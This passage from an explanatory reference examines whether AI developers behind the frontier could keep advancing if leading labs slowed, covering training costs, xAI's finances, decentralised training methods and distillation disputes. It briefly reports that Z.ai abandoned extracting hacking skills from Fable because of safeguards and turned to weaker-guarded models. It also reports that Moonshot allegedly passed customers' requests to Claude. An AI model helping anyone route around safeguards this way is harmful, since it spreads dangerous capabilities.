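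Much of the rest pays for serving customers. Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter, a little over twice what it spent on compute. A laggard that only trains a model and publishes the weights can avoid the cost of serving it, but gives up the income.

The cost of experiments is harder to avoid. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion and cites a report that the company spent $4.1 billion on training models. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, $4.1 billion would pay for 20 to 30 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. If most of Anthropic's final runs were smaller than 10²⁶ FLOP, a large share of the money must have gone to work that never became a product, such as trials of new designs, smaller practice runs and failed runs. The formula also assumes that the final run succeeds the first time, but a developer that abandons a run halfway and starts again pays 50 per cent more.

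Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to show how experiments limit progress:

rate of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

A laboratory with as many researchers as a leader but a tenth of its research compute would improve its methods about 35 per cent as fast. If it also had a tenth of the researchers, it would improve them a tenth as fast. The exponents behind these estimates are one person's judgement, but whatever their exact values, researchers without enough chips cannot find out which of their ideas work. AI models that do research add to the labour but still need chips for their experiments. METR attributed 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that AI's share is less than half after accounting for growth in the company's research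 compute.

Reinforcement learning adds to the cost. The model attempts each task many times, and a program or a person grades the attempts. Generating these attempts uses a chip's arithmetic less efficiently than pretraining does, so 40 per cent utilisation is optimistic for this stage. Somebody also has to write the tasks and the grading programs. The $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for turning V3 into R1 covered only the chips, and developers have since expanded this kind of training.

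Salaries can match the price of the training run. A laboratory with 300 employees who cost an average of $500,000 each would spend $150 million a year on staff, about the price of 10²⁶ FLOP at $2 per chip-hour. The headcount and average cost are illustrative, but DeepSeek and Moonshot each have roughly a few hundred people, and they compete with the leading developers for the same specialists.

A developer behind the frontier could use a published recipe to skip most of the experiments, but would still have to pay for the final training run and the staff.

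### Why cheaper training does not close the gap by itself

Falling costs help leading developers as well as those behind them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms: more actors can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and every actor can reach a higher level on its existing budget (the performance effect).

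Suppose that a leader spends $200 million on a training run and a laggard spends $20 million. Over the next year, better methods cut the cost of training a given model to a sixth. The laggard's $20 million can then train a model that would have cost $120 million a year earlier, and the leader's $200 million can train one that would have cost $1.2 billion. About three months later, the laggard can afford to match the leader's original model, but the leader still has a tenfold advantage in effective compute, the product of compute and efficiency.

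Large investors should therefore usually be the first to discover a new capability, including a dangerous one. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that it is especially important for these investors to test their models and share what they learn about the risks. Governments would then have some time to prepare defences before the capability became widely affordable.

The calculation assumes that every developer learns of improvements at the same time. In the comparison between the Google model and Minitron, Mertens and colleagues attribute about half of the efficiency gain to company-specific techniques. If those techniques stay secret, the leader benefits from all the progress and the laggard only from the shared half, so the gap widens. The gap narrows if the laggard can copy the leader's methods soon after they appear, or start from a model that someone else has trained.

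A large lead also gives little protection against dangers that depend on a model's absolute capability. A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon can do so even if a leading developer has a much better model. The better model might help develop a vaccine or detect the attack, but only if its owner uses it for that in time.

During a slowdown, the leaders would lose some of the performance effect, while the access effect would continue as long as methods kept improving and spreading. How much the leaders lost would depend on what they limited. If they capped the size of their training runs but kept improving their methods sixfold a year, their effective compute would still grow sixfold a year. It grew faster when training runs were also getting larger, but Anthropic's disclosure suggests that larger runs had come to contribute less to that growth than better methods did.

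## Could a wealthy individual or a pool of scattered computers train a frontier model?

Only the very richest people could pay for a frontier laboratory themselves. Elon Musk, who has come closest, relied on outside investors and a large company. Owners of scattered computers have pooled them over the internet to train language models, but their largest completed run used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest known frontier run.

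### What a private fortune can pay for

At late-2026 rental prices, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $140 million to $280 million, which most billionaires could raise. Keeping a laboratory near the frontier for years costs far more. SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, had to publish its accounts before listing on the stock market in June, and they show roughly how much. Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1* puts spending on AI data centres and chips at $12.7 billion in 2025. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* gives $7.72 billion for the first quarter of 2026, a rate of about $31 billion a year. According to the newsletter The Innovation Attorney, the AI business, which includes the social network X, spent $14 billion more in cash in 2025 than it brought in.

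Part of that money bought data centres that SpaceX now rents out, so the research alone cost less. But renting is expensive too. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, until May 2029 for capacity at SpaceX's Colossus data centres.

On paper, Musk could pay such sums himself. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) said SpaceX's listing could make him the world's first trillionaire. The company went public at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion, and his stake of a little under half was worth roughly $850 billion. But to spend that wealth, he would have to borrow against his shares or sell them, and large sales push the price down and weaken his control. In 2022, when he bought Twitter for $44 billion, he sold about $23 billion of Tesla shares, and the deal still needed about $13 billion in loans and several billion from other investors.

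Suppose a founder can turn a fifth of a fortune into cash within a few years. A person with $10 billion would then have $2 billion. That could fund a laboratory like Moonshot for a while, but it would last less than two months at the rate SpaceX's AI business used cash in 2025. A person with $100 billion would have $20 billion, enough for about 17 months at that rate. The fifth is only an illustration, but even someone who could spend a whole $10 billion fortune would run out in under nine months. An ordinary billionaire can therefore pay for a laboratory that follows the frontier, but can't keep one at the frontier.

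### What money does not buy at once

Woodward and Rogoyski describe shortages of AI chips and of the memory they need, so a newcomer may have to wait behind existing customers. Musk could skip the wait because he ran several companies. In December 2023 he had Nvidia send X 12,000 H100 chips meant for Tesla, and Tesla took X's later orders in exchange.

Buildings and electricity can take longer. The first estimates Musk received for building a new data centre were 18 to 24 months. xAI instead moved into an empty Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee, but the factory's grid connection supplied 8 megawatts and the 100,000 chips xAI planned to install needed 150. The company brought in gas turbines and did not get a 150-megawatt grid connection until November 2024. At the same power per chip, even the 29,000 chips for a single 10²⁶ FLOP run would need about 44 megawatts.

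Experienced people are also scarce. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier. A rich founder can hire some of them but may not keep them. All 11 researchers who founded xAI with Musk had left by the end of March 2026.

A new laboratory also needs software that keeps thousands of chips working together. Free packages such as Megatron-LM provide a start, but the software must also handle frequent breakdowns. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours (cited in Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). Faulty chips and memory caused most of the interruptions. After each one, the system has to find the fault, swap in a spare and restart from a saved copy of the model.

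A founder who rents a finished cluster avoids the wait for power and buildings, but still has to find a cluster large enough and people who can use it.

### xAI and its Colossus data centres

xAI is the best test of how quickly a very rich founder can reach the frontier. Musk founded it in March 2023, and it released its first model, Grok 1, that November. By December 2024 it had raised more than $12 billion, with BlackRock, Fidelity and Sequoia Capital among the investors. The Memphis site, Colossus, opened with 100,000 Nvidia chips after 122 days of construction, and xAI doubled that number about three months later.

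xAI reached the frontier with Grok 4 in July 2025, 28 months after its founding. It had some help from a leader. Musk said in court in April 2026 that xAI had "partly" used distillation from OpenAI's models to develop Grok.

The company's position has fluctuated. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gives Grok 4.6 a score of 61 in August 2026, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind two Anthropic models at 62 and 63. The earlier Grok 4.3 had scored only 38. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder version of the index. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the first five places and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth, so no Grok model placed higher than seventh. Grok also led on none of the index's nine tests, while Moonshot and Meta led on one each.

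Musk shared these costs with xAI's outside investors and, once SpaceX bought xAI with its own shares, with SpaceX's shareholders. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, covers only part of the AI spending, although Futurum Group describes it as the engine that pays for the AI work. Starlink brought in $3.25 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At its 2025 profit margin of 63 per cent, before interest, tax and depreciation, that would leave about $2 billion, roughly a quarter of what SpaceX spent on AI equipment that quarter. SpaceX's cash fell by nearly $9 billion over the same period, and its debt stood at $29.1 billion.

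xAI is therefore a large company led by a rich founder, not one person acting alone. It had more than 1,200 employees in 2025, and it depends on lenders, suppliers and a stock market. But Musk controls about 82 per cent of the votes at SpaceX. If the other shareholders wanted the company to join a slowdown, he could refuse, and if he wanted to join, they could not easily outvote him.

Colossus also shows how quickly computing power could change hands. Since May 2026 Anthropic has been renting all the capacity of the original site, which Musk built to compete with the leading developers. If Anthropic slowed down and gave up that capacity, SpaceX could use the chips to train Grok, unless it had joined the slowdown too.

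### Other founders and donors

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, helped launch a start-up called Project Prometheus in November 2025 with $6.2 billion, part of it his own money. By December it had hired more than 120 people, including researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta, so a wealthy founder can evidently assemble a team quickly. However, Prometheus works on AI for engineering and manufacturing, which makes it weak evidence on whether a founder can buy a general frontier model. DeepSeek, backed by its founder's hedge fund, is a better example of private wealth producing a model close to the frontier.

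A donor can also give chips to people who already know how to train models. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced such a gift in September from the family foundation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Marin, an open research project, is using it to train a model with 23 billion active parameters on 18 trillion tokens, and expected to finish pretraining on 1 December. The run takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three quarters of what DeepSeek's V3 needed, and would cost roughly $3.5 million to $7 million at late-2026 rental prices. Like Ai2, Marin publishes its code, experiments and training logs.

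### Why training needs fast links between chips

People without a rich backer can pool hardware they already own, but slow connections make it hard to train one model on machines in different places. In data parallelism, a common way of dividing the work, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, processes different text, and calculates how its copy's parameters should change. The groups then exchange and average these changes before the next step to keep the copies identical.

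Chips in the same server can exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and servers in the same data centre can exchange tens of gigabytes. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, which is less than a hundredth of a gigabyte. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would mean for a model the size of V3, with 671 billion parameters and 32 bits for each change. Sending and receiving one full set of changes would take

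2 × (671 × 10⁹) × 32 / (60 × 10⁶) ≈ 716,000 seconds,

or about eight days. V3's training took about 235,000 steps, so communication alone would last about 5,000 years.

### How scattered computers can train one model

The main solution is to communicate less often. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which every site starts with the same parameters, θ, and trains by itself for many steps. Site *r* ends up with slightly different parameters, θᵣ, and reports only its total change, Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ. With R sites, the new shared model is

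θ_new = θ − α × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R) / R,

where α sets how far the shared model moves. If α is 1, the new model is simply the average of the sites' models. DiLoCo worked with up to 500 steps between exchanges and only a small loss in quality, which cut the traffic 500-fold.

Sites can also send less data in each exchange. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each site trained for 30 steps between exchanges, then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes to the model's parameters. Each change sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so every block of 4,096 took 896 bits instead of 131,072. This 146-fold reduction shrank one update to the 72-billion-parameter model from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Each site kept a record of the changes it left out and added most of them to later updates.

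Anyone with suitable hardware could join that run, so the organisers needed a defence against cheats. A program called a validator tested whether a participant's update improved the model's predictions on sample text. An update should help most on the text assigned to that participant for training. If it helped more on other text, the participant had probably copied someone else's work, so the validator gave them a negative score. The system paid useful participants through Bittensor, a blockchain network.

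Data parallelism still requires each site to hold the whole model. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, and few volunteers own comparable hardware. Renting eight B200s costs about $50 an hour, according to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*.

Avraham and colleagues, at the start-up Pluralis Research, found a way to train a smaller model on home computers. They divided its layers into seven consecutive stages. Each machine held one stage, and no participant ever held the complete model. Text passes through a machine at every stage, and the system compresses the signal between stages about a hundredfold. If a machine disappears, the system sends its work to another one with the same stage. Over 40 days, 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips, joined 669 times and left 607 times.

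Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pretraining, because many machines can attempt tasks separately and send back only the results. The start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, starting from an open-weight model made by Alibaba. Outside tests suggested INTELLECT-2 was slightly worse than Alibaba's model, though the decentralised training may not have been the cause. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, a larger successor, in one place.

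### What the slow links cost

DiLoCo works less well as more sites take part. Epoch AI notes that going from one site to eight lowers a model's quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a run in one data centre to produce an equally good model. Newer methods may reduce this penalty. In *SPICE* (2026), each site sends fewer numbers to more of the other sites, which limits the loss in quality as sites are added.

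Slow links also waste some of the chips' time. The home computers in the Pluralis run processed 63 per cent as many tokens per unit of computing power as a data centre with H100 chips would have. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports about 65 per cent of data-centre speed for a much larger model on better hardware.

These losses are bearable. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes training a 36-billion-parameter model twice, once over the company's Psyche network and once in one place, and concludes that the network is good enough for production models. But this was further training of an existing model, which is much less demanding than pretraining a new one.

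### The largest runs so far

The compute figures below use the rule of six operations per parameter per token. This section uses Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the compute needed to train a frontier model.

| Pretraining run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Grok 4 used | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 8,300 times as much | Invited sites, up to 112 H100s |
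| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1,700 times as much | Invited sites |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 1,000 times as much | Anyone with eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research, July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 19,000 times as much | 330 machines, mostly home computers |

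The record is therefore three orders of magnitude below the frontier, and the best run on home computers is more than four orders below it. Covenant-72B is much closer to the leading open-weight models, since V3 took only about seven times as much compute. But the chips the Huang foundation gave Marin were enough for a run five times as large as Covenant-72B.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released 32 months earlier. It did slightly worse than Llama 2 on some other tests, but it was trained on only about half as much text. Decentralised training can therefore produce a sound model for its size. Consilience scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing.

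Larger parameter counts since then do not mean larger training runs. TAO Daily calls Orion-100B the largest decentralised run ever announced because the model has 100 billion parameters. It ran on 48 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in five American data centres. At the 30 per cent utilisation that Cruz reports, those chips do about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. They would need more than three years to match the compute used to train Covenant-72B and about 3,500 years to match Grok 4's. The blockchain company 0G points to a 2025 model with 107 billion parameters, but that was a demonstration of a training framework. 0G credits Covenant-72B with producing a working model that people can download.

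### How large could the pool become?

The compute used in decentralised training runs grew about 20-fold a year between 2020 and 2025, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held, but thought this unlikely to happen by 2030. Since then, growth seems to have stalled. The largest decentralised runs in Epoch AI's count had used up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so another 20-fold increase would have meant a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B did not exceed 6 × 10²³ FLOP. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans for a far larger model on the same network, but nobody appears to have finished one.

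The world has enough hardware for much larger runs, but its owners would have to be willing to lend it. At the end of 2025 there were AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s, and the largest data centre held less than 2 per cent of them. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could do 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. That is enough for about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly what it took to train GPT-4. This estimate is optimistic because it ignores the time lost to slow links, and because training a language model is a very different calculation from the protein folding simulations that Folding@home runs.

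The Pluralis run gives a more direct estimate. If machines like those 330 worked just as efficiently in a much larger group, it would take about 1.3 million of them to complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 40 days. Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak, and people joined it to help medical research.

Paying computer owners could attract more of them than relying on goodwill. Epoch AI values the equipment that Bitcoin miners run for profit at about $30 billion, and estimates that the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But somebody would have to pay for decentralised training on that scale, and a backer with that much money could usually get a better model by renting or building a data centre. Covenant AI already had trouble finding enough participants, and the organisers had to lengthen the training schedule because too few took part at one stage.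 Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) counts about 20 participants, while BlockEden.xyz counts more than 70, perhaps including everyone who joined at any point.

### Who benefits from better methods?

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two uses of the same techniques. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates data centres in different places. In decentralised training, a community contributes the computers and no central organisation is in charge. No project had achieved fully decentralised training by July 2025, and even the later Pluralis run relied on company servers to admit machines and monitor progress.

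Kryś and colleagues argue that these methods change who can combine their computing power but do not reduce how much a model needs. A thousand small owners may together be able to train a model that none of them could train alone, but they would still need as many operations as a company with one large data centre, or more once losses are included. By mid-2025 the most prominent start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million in total, roughly the lowest cost of a single 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

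The leading companies can also adopt any method that works. In April 2026, Google DeepMind described a version of DiLoCo that trained a model across distant sites more than 20 times faster than conventional methods. This version can also combine different generations of Google's chips and use idle ones. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates that a company with ten gigawatts spread over several data centres could complete a training run 100 times the size of Grok 4's in about 100 days.

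In an ordinary race, better training methods would help the leaders at least as much as the volunteers. In a slowdown, the leaders might choose not to use those methods, and the volunteers could catch up if the frontier stopped advancing. To repeat a run like Grok 4's, they would still need about a thousand times as much compute as Covenant-72B used, or they would have to wait for more efficient training to reduce that amount.

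## Would the laggards keep advancing if the leaders slowed?

The measured lags don't show whether the laggards would keep advancing. A developer that stays four months behind the frontier is improving as fast as the leaders, whether it does its own research or copies everything. Suppose the frontier rises by 15 points a year on the ECI. One laggard might gain all 15 from its own work, while another gains 5 from its own work and 10 by copying the leaders. If the leaders stopped, the first would soon overtake them. The second would slow to 5 points a year once it had copied everything it could from them.

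Epoch AI lists three ways for a lab with little compute to keep up: improving its own algorithms and data faster than labs with more compute do, copying their innovations, and using their models, for instance to generate training data. Only the first could take it past the frontier.

### What laggards get from the leaders

Laggards borrow from the leaders most familiarly by using their published methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 17 pretraining methods used in DeepSeek's V3, five of which DeepSeek developed. A slowdown could cut off the leaders' future papers, but laggards would still have the existing ones, which stay useful for years. Barnett's examples date from 2016 to 2022, and the models he studied still used them in 2024.

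Laggards also learn from the leaders what is possible, as DeepSeek did from OpenAI's o1. They would stop learning this way once they had matched everything the leaders had shown, provided that the leaders also stopped announcing results. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public, but when it described the model's hacking abilities in April, every other developer learned that they were achievable. Disclosures meant to support pacing can have the same effect. Smaller developers learned from Kaplan's December statement that several of the year's best models had cost no more to train than they could afford.

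A slowdown could also affect the laggards through suppliers. The leading American laboratories pay data companies large sums for reinforcement-learning environments, sets of tasks with automatic grading. Lambert reports that followers, often in China, later buy these environments at a steep discount. If the leaders ordered fewer, the discounted supply would presumably shrink later. But a leader that only postponed pretraining might order as many as before.

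People who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, interned at Google Brain and Meta before he returned to Beijing, according to an opinion article from the think tank CEPA. The same article says DeepSeek's founder reportedly hired home-grown researchers deliberately, so a laggard can do well without recruiting from the leaders.

Finally, laggards use the leaders' commercial models to generate training data, write code and help with experiments. How much of this continues during a slowdown depends on what the leaders do with their products.

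| What laggards borrow | Leaders slow training but keep selling access | Leaders also hold back new models |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Old papers remain; fewer new ones over the following years | The same, unless leaders also stop publishing |
| Knowledge of what is possible | Runs out when laggards match the newest model | Runs out sooner, if leaders keep their results secret |
| Second-hand training tasks | Continue while leaders keep ordering new ones | The same |
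| Staff | Can move at any time | The same |
| Model answers for training | Continue, with less to gain as laggards catch up | Limited at once to models already on sale |
| AI research assistants | Continue | Limited at once to models already on sale or published |

### The accusations against Moonshot

The US government and Anthropic both say that Moonshot trained its models on the outputs of American models without permission. Anthropic first made the accusation in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude by the Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax.

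On 22 July, days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that AI researchers complained that he had offered no evidence, and that some pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

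Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Anthropic had first released Fable 5 on 9 June, but the model was unavailable for most of that month. Xian's dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot used Fable's answers throughout K3's training, but they don't rule out that it used them in the last stages, which can be much shorter than pretraining.

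China's Commerce Ministry also rejected the accusation and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries (translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA repeated the accusation in a joint advisory. They named Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, and said the activity dated back to at least late 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Beijing called the accusations unfounded and credited Chinese progress to self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

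Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published two days after the advisory, is the most detailed account so far. The company attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, and more than 151 million to Alibaba. It also said that over ten days Moonshot had passed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude, shown the customers the answers as if they came from Kimi, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot declined Bloomberg's request for comment, according to 林's *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (2026). Outsiders cannot check the counts against Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

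Unlike Kratsios, Anthropic says that Moonshot used its Opus models and doesn't mention Moonshot using Fable. Xian's argument about the 15 days is therefore a fair reply to the White House but not to Anthropic, whose count starts in May.

If Moonshot did forward requests, some tests of Kimi may be wrong, because anyone who tested it through Moonshot's own service could have been scoring Claude without knowing it. 林 notes that judging Kimi's own ability requires confirming which model did the work. Testers who ran the downloaded weights on other computers would not have had this problem.

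### How much does distillation help?

Anthropic says that, in its own research, distillation brought significant gains in programming, reasoning and agent tasks with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It gives no figure and doesn't estimate how much worse Kimi K3 would have been without Claude.

Distillation could not have replaced pretraining, as a rough estimate of the data volume shows. If each of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges with Claude contained 5,000 tokens (an assumption, since Anthropic doesn't give their length), they would total about 115 billion tokens. Moonshot pretrained the older Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, more than 130 times as many. But a small amount of good data can make a large difference in the later stages of training.

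Even in those stages, some practitioners think that other things matter more than distillation. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) says that developers mostly use distilled data to give a model a starting point, and that the large gains come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Beren, who works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, suspects that Chinese laboratories do so mainly because it is much cheaper than hiring experts to write the data. China has plenty of them. On this view, a laggard that lost access to Claude would pay more and progress more slowly for a while, but it would keep advancing. Lambert likewise thinks that people who treat distillation as the key to Chinese progress underrate the training environments.

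A cut-off should hurt independent Chinese laboratories more than those inside large technology companies. The newsletter Interconnected argues that the independent ones distil because they lack good data, while the others can draw on data from their parent companies' other products. But by Anthropic's count, Alibaba collected over six times as many exchanges with Claude as the independent laboratory Moonshot did, so even a company with plenty of its own data seems to find Claude's answers valuable.

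Laggards can also learn from each other. According to Lambert's *How distillation is used today*, the best open-weight models are now good enough to generate training data, so laggards don't need Claude or GPT for this. American companies already build on Chinese models. Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to produce early data for the later training of Inkling, and the maker of the programming tool Cursor has acknowledged basing one of its main products on the same model (Fortune, 2026). If the leaders withdrew their models tomorrow, laggards would still have a good source of training data, though it would be limited to what the best open-weight model can do.

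Holding back a model seems to protect it from distillation. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public cannot use. Safeguards on a public model can also help, but they may only divert the effort to other models. Z.ai tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. During a slowdown, laggards would similarly turn to whichever leader was still selling the strongest model with the weakest safeguards.

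### What laggards have developed themselves

Chinese developers no longer depend on American weights. Many first built on Meta's Llama, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) recounts, but the strongest soon moved to their own models. Chinese developers also publish original methods. Moonshot AI attributes Kimi K3's main design changes to two of these, Kimi Linear for long inputs and Attention Residuals for the links between layers. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* finds that K3 combines them with a component essentially the same as one in Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra. It also finds that DeepSeek V4 had already changed the part of the network that Attention Residuals modifies.

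These developers could keep exchanging methods even if the leaders stopped publishing altogether. However, most of K3's changes make a model cheaper to run, which takes a different skill from finding a new kind of capability, as OpenAI did with o1 and Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Laggards have a much better record of reproducing such advances than of making them.

Inventing a method also takes experiments, and laggards have fewer chips to run them on. In July 2025, Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to find out how much compute past inventions had needed. He collected 36 pretraining methods used in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek's V3 and the earlier models they were based on. For each method, he added up the compute used in the experiments reported in the original paper and noted how fast the researchers' hardware was.

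Some famous inventions took very little compute. The experiments for the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 could now do that much arithmetic in a little over a day. Nine of the 36 methods took almost no compute, often because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, and researchers can check those without training a whole model.

Barnett also found that researchers could have developed about half of the methods even if nobody had been allowed more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The share was the same under a limit of eight H100s. DeepSeek and Moonshot have far more hardware than either limit would allow. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

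The study probably understates how much compute invention takes. It includes only published experiments, so it misses most failures and often the later work of checking that a method still helps in a large model. It also leaves out everything developers do after pretraining and the methods that the closed laboratories kept secret. On the other hand, researchers with less compute might have found less compute-intensive ways to test the same ideas.

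The experiments are also becoming more expensive. Among methods that needed significant compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. The cost of a typical successful experiment has therefore nearly doubled each year. If the trend continues, the median successful experiment in 2028 will use 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost $1.4 million to $2.8 million at late-2026 rental prices. Moonshot, which raised $2 billion in May according to Fortune, could easily afford that. But if only one idea in fifty works and each idea needs a full-sized test, a single success would cost $70 million to $140 million.

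Well-funded laggards would therefore probably keep improving if the leaders slowed down, but more slowly than in 2026, when they drew on the leaders' discoveries and models as well as their own work. It is uncertain how much more slowly, because nobody has observed a strong laggard without leaders to follow.

### Could AI do the research instead?

AI models that can do research might make up for the leaders' slowdown. Such models have already sped up Anthropic's research, and a similar model might speed up a laggard's research by a similar amount.

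Laggards already use the leaders' models this way. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help build its internal infrastructure for developing models, to create reinforcement-learning environments and to study new model designs. Z.ai had Claude write training tasks, supply solutions and score data. SenseTime, another Chinese company, used Claude to launch and monitor training runs. A leader that stopped selling access would end this, but laggards would still have the open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

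Those models are good enough to help, since the best of them rival the leaders' models at ordinary programming and at writing fast code for AI chips. The methods in Barnett's study that took almost no compute depended largely on this kind of programming. An AI model could therefore speed up some of the work that a chip shortage slows least.

Kimi is much weaker at machine-learning research itself, and even with a model as good as Claude Fable 5.2, a laggard would still need chips for its experiments. By Greenblatt's equation for labour and research compute, a laboratory with a tenth of a leader's researchers and research compute would have to make those researchers about 66 times as productive to improve its methods as fast as the leader.

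No equation of this kind is reliable for such large changes. A laboratory with AI systems that are excellent researchers might also need fewer experiments, because it would choose them better. But those systems would take up chips that could otherwise run experiments. CEPA calls compute the deciding factor between American and Chinese developers, because Huawei can make only a fraction as many advanced chips as American companies can get.

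On present evidence, AI helps laggards advance faster, but they still depend on the leaders. That could change during a slowdown, even if the leaders stopped advancing, if laggards built a model as good at research as the ones the leaders were using in the autumn of 2026. They would then have the same kind of help that led Amodei to call for a slowdown, though with fewer chips.

### Where staff and money would go

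A slowdown could push researchers towards the laggards. If it lasted, some of the people whom Anthropic has moved from capability work to safety might want to leave. They could join a competitor quickly, because California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, does not enforce most agreements that would prevent it. A few dozen researchers could pass on methods that the leaders had never published, and the leaders could do little to get that knowledge back.

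The July letter suggests that many employees would stay, since people who asked for the means to slow down would be unlikely to leave because their employer slowed down. Those who joined a laggard would also have fewer chips for their experiments. The greater risk probably comes from a few people who know the most valuable methods and disagree with the slowdown.

A slowdown by the leaders could make it easier or harder for laggards to fund their work. If investors saw the slowdown as temporary and limited to the leaders, they might back laggards more readily, because new models would take longer to become outdated. Leaders that trained less might also rent fewer chips, which would lower the price for everyone else. But if investors expected governments to extend the limits to all developers, or lost faith in the growth of AI generally, laggards would have trouble raising money.

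Moonshot is vulnerable to a loss of investor interest. Fortune reports that the May investment valued it at more than $20 billion, while its yearly revenue was running at a little over $200 million. Investors who pay about a hundred times revenue are counting on very rapid growth. But Moonshot's backers include Alibaba and Tencent, which can use good models themselves and may be more patient than a venture fund. Amazon and Meta don't need outside investors. A general loss of interest would therefore stop many start-ups before it stopped the large companies just behind the frontier.

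## How much time would a slowdown by the leaders gain?

How much time a slowdown gains depends mainly on how far behind the other developers are and how fast they would advance without the leaders. Measurements provide a rough estimate of that gap but almost no information about that speed, so the model below covers more than one case. It is this reference's own illustration, not a published forecast.

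### A simple model of catching up

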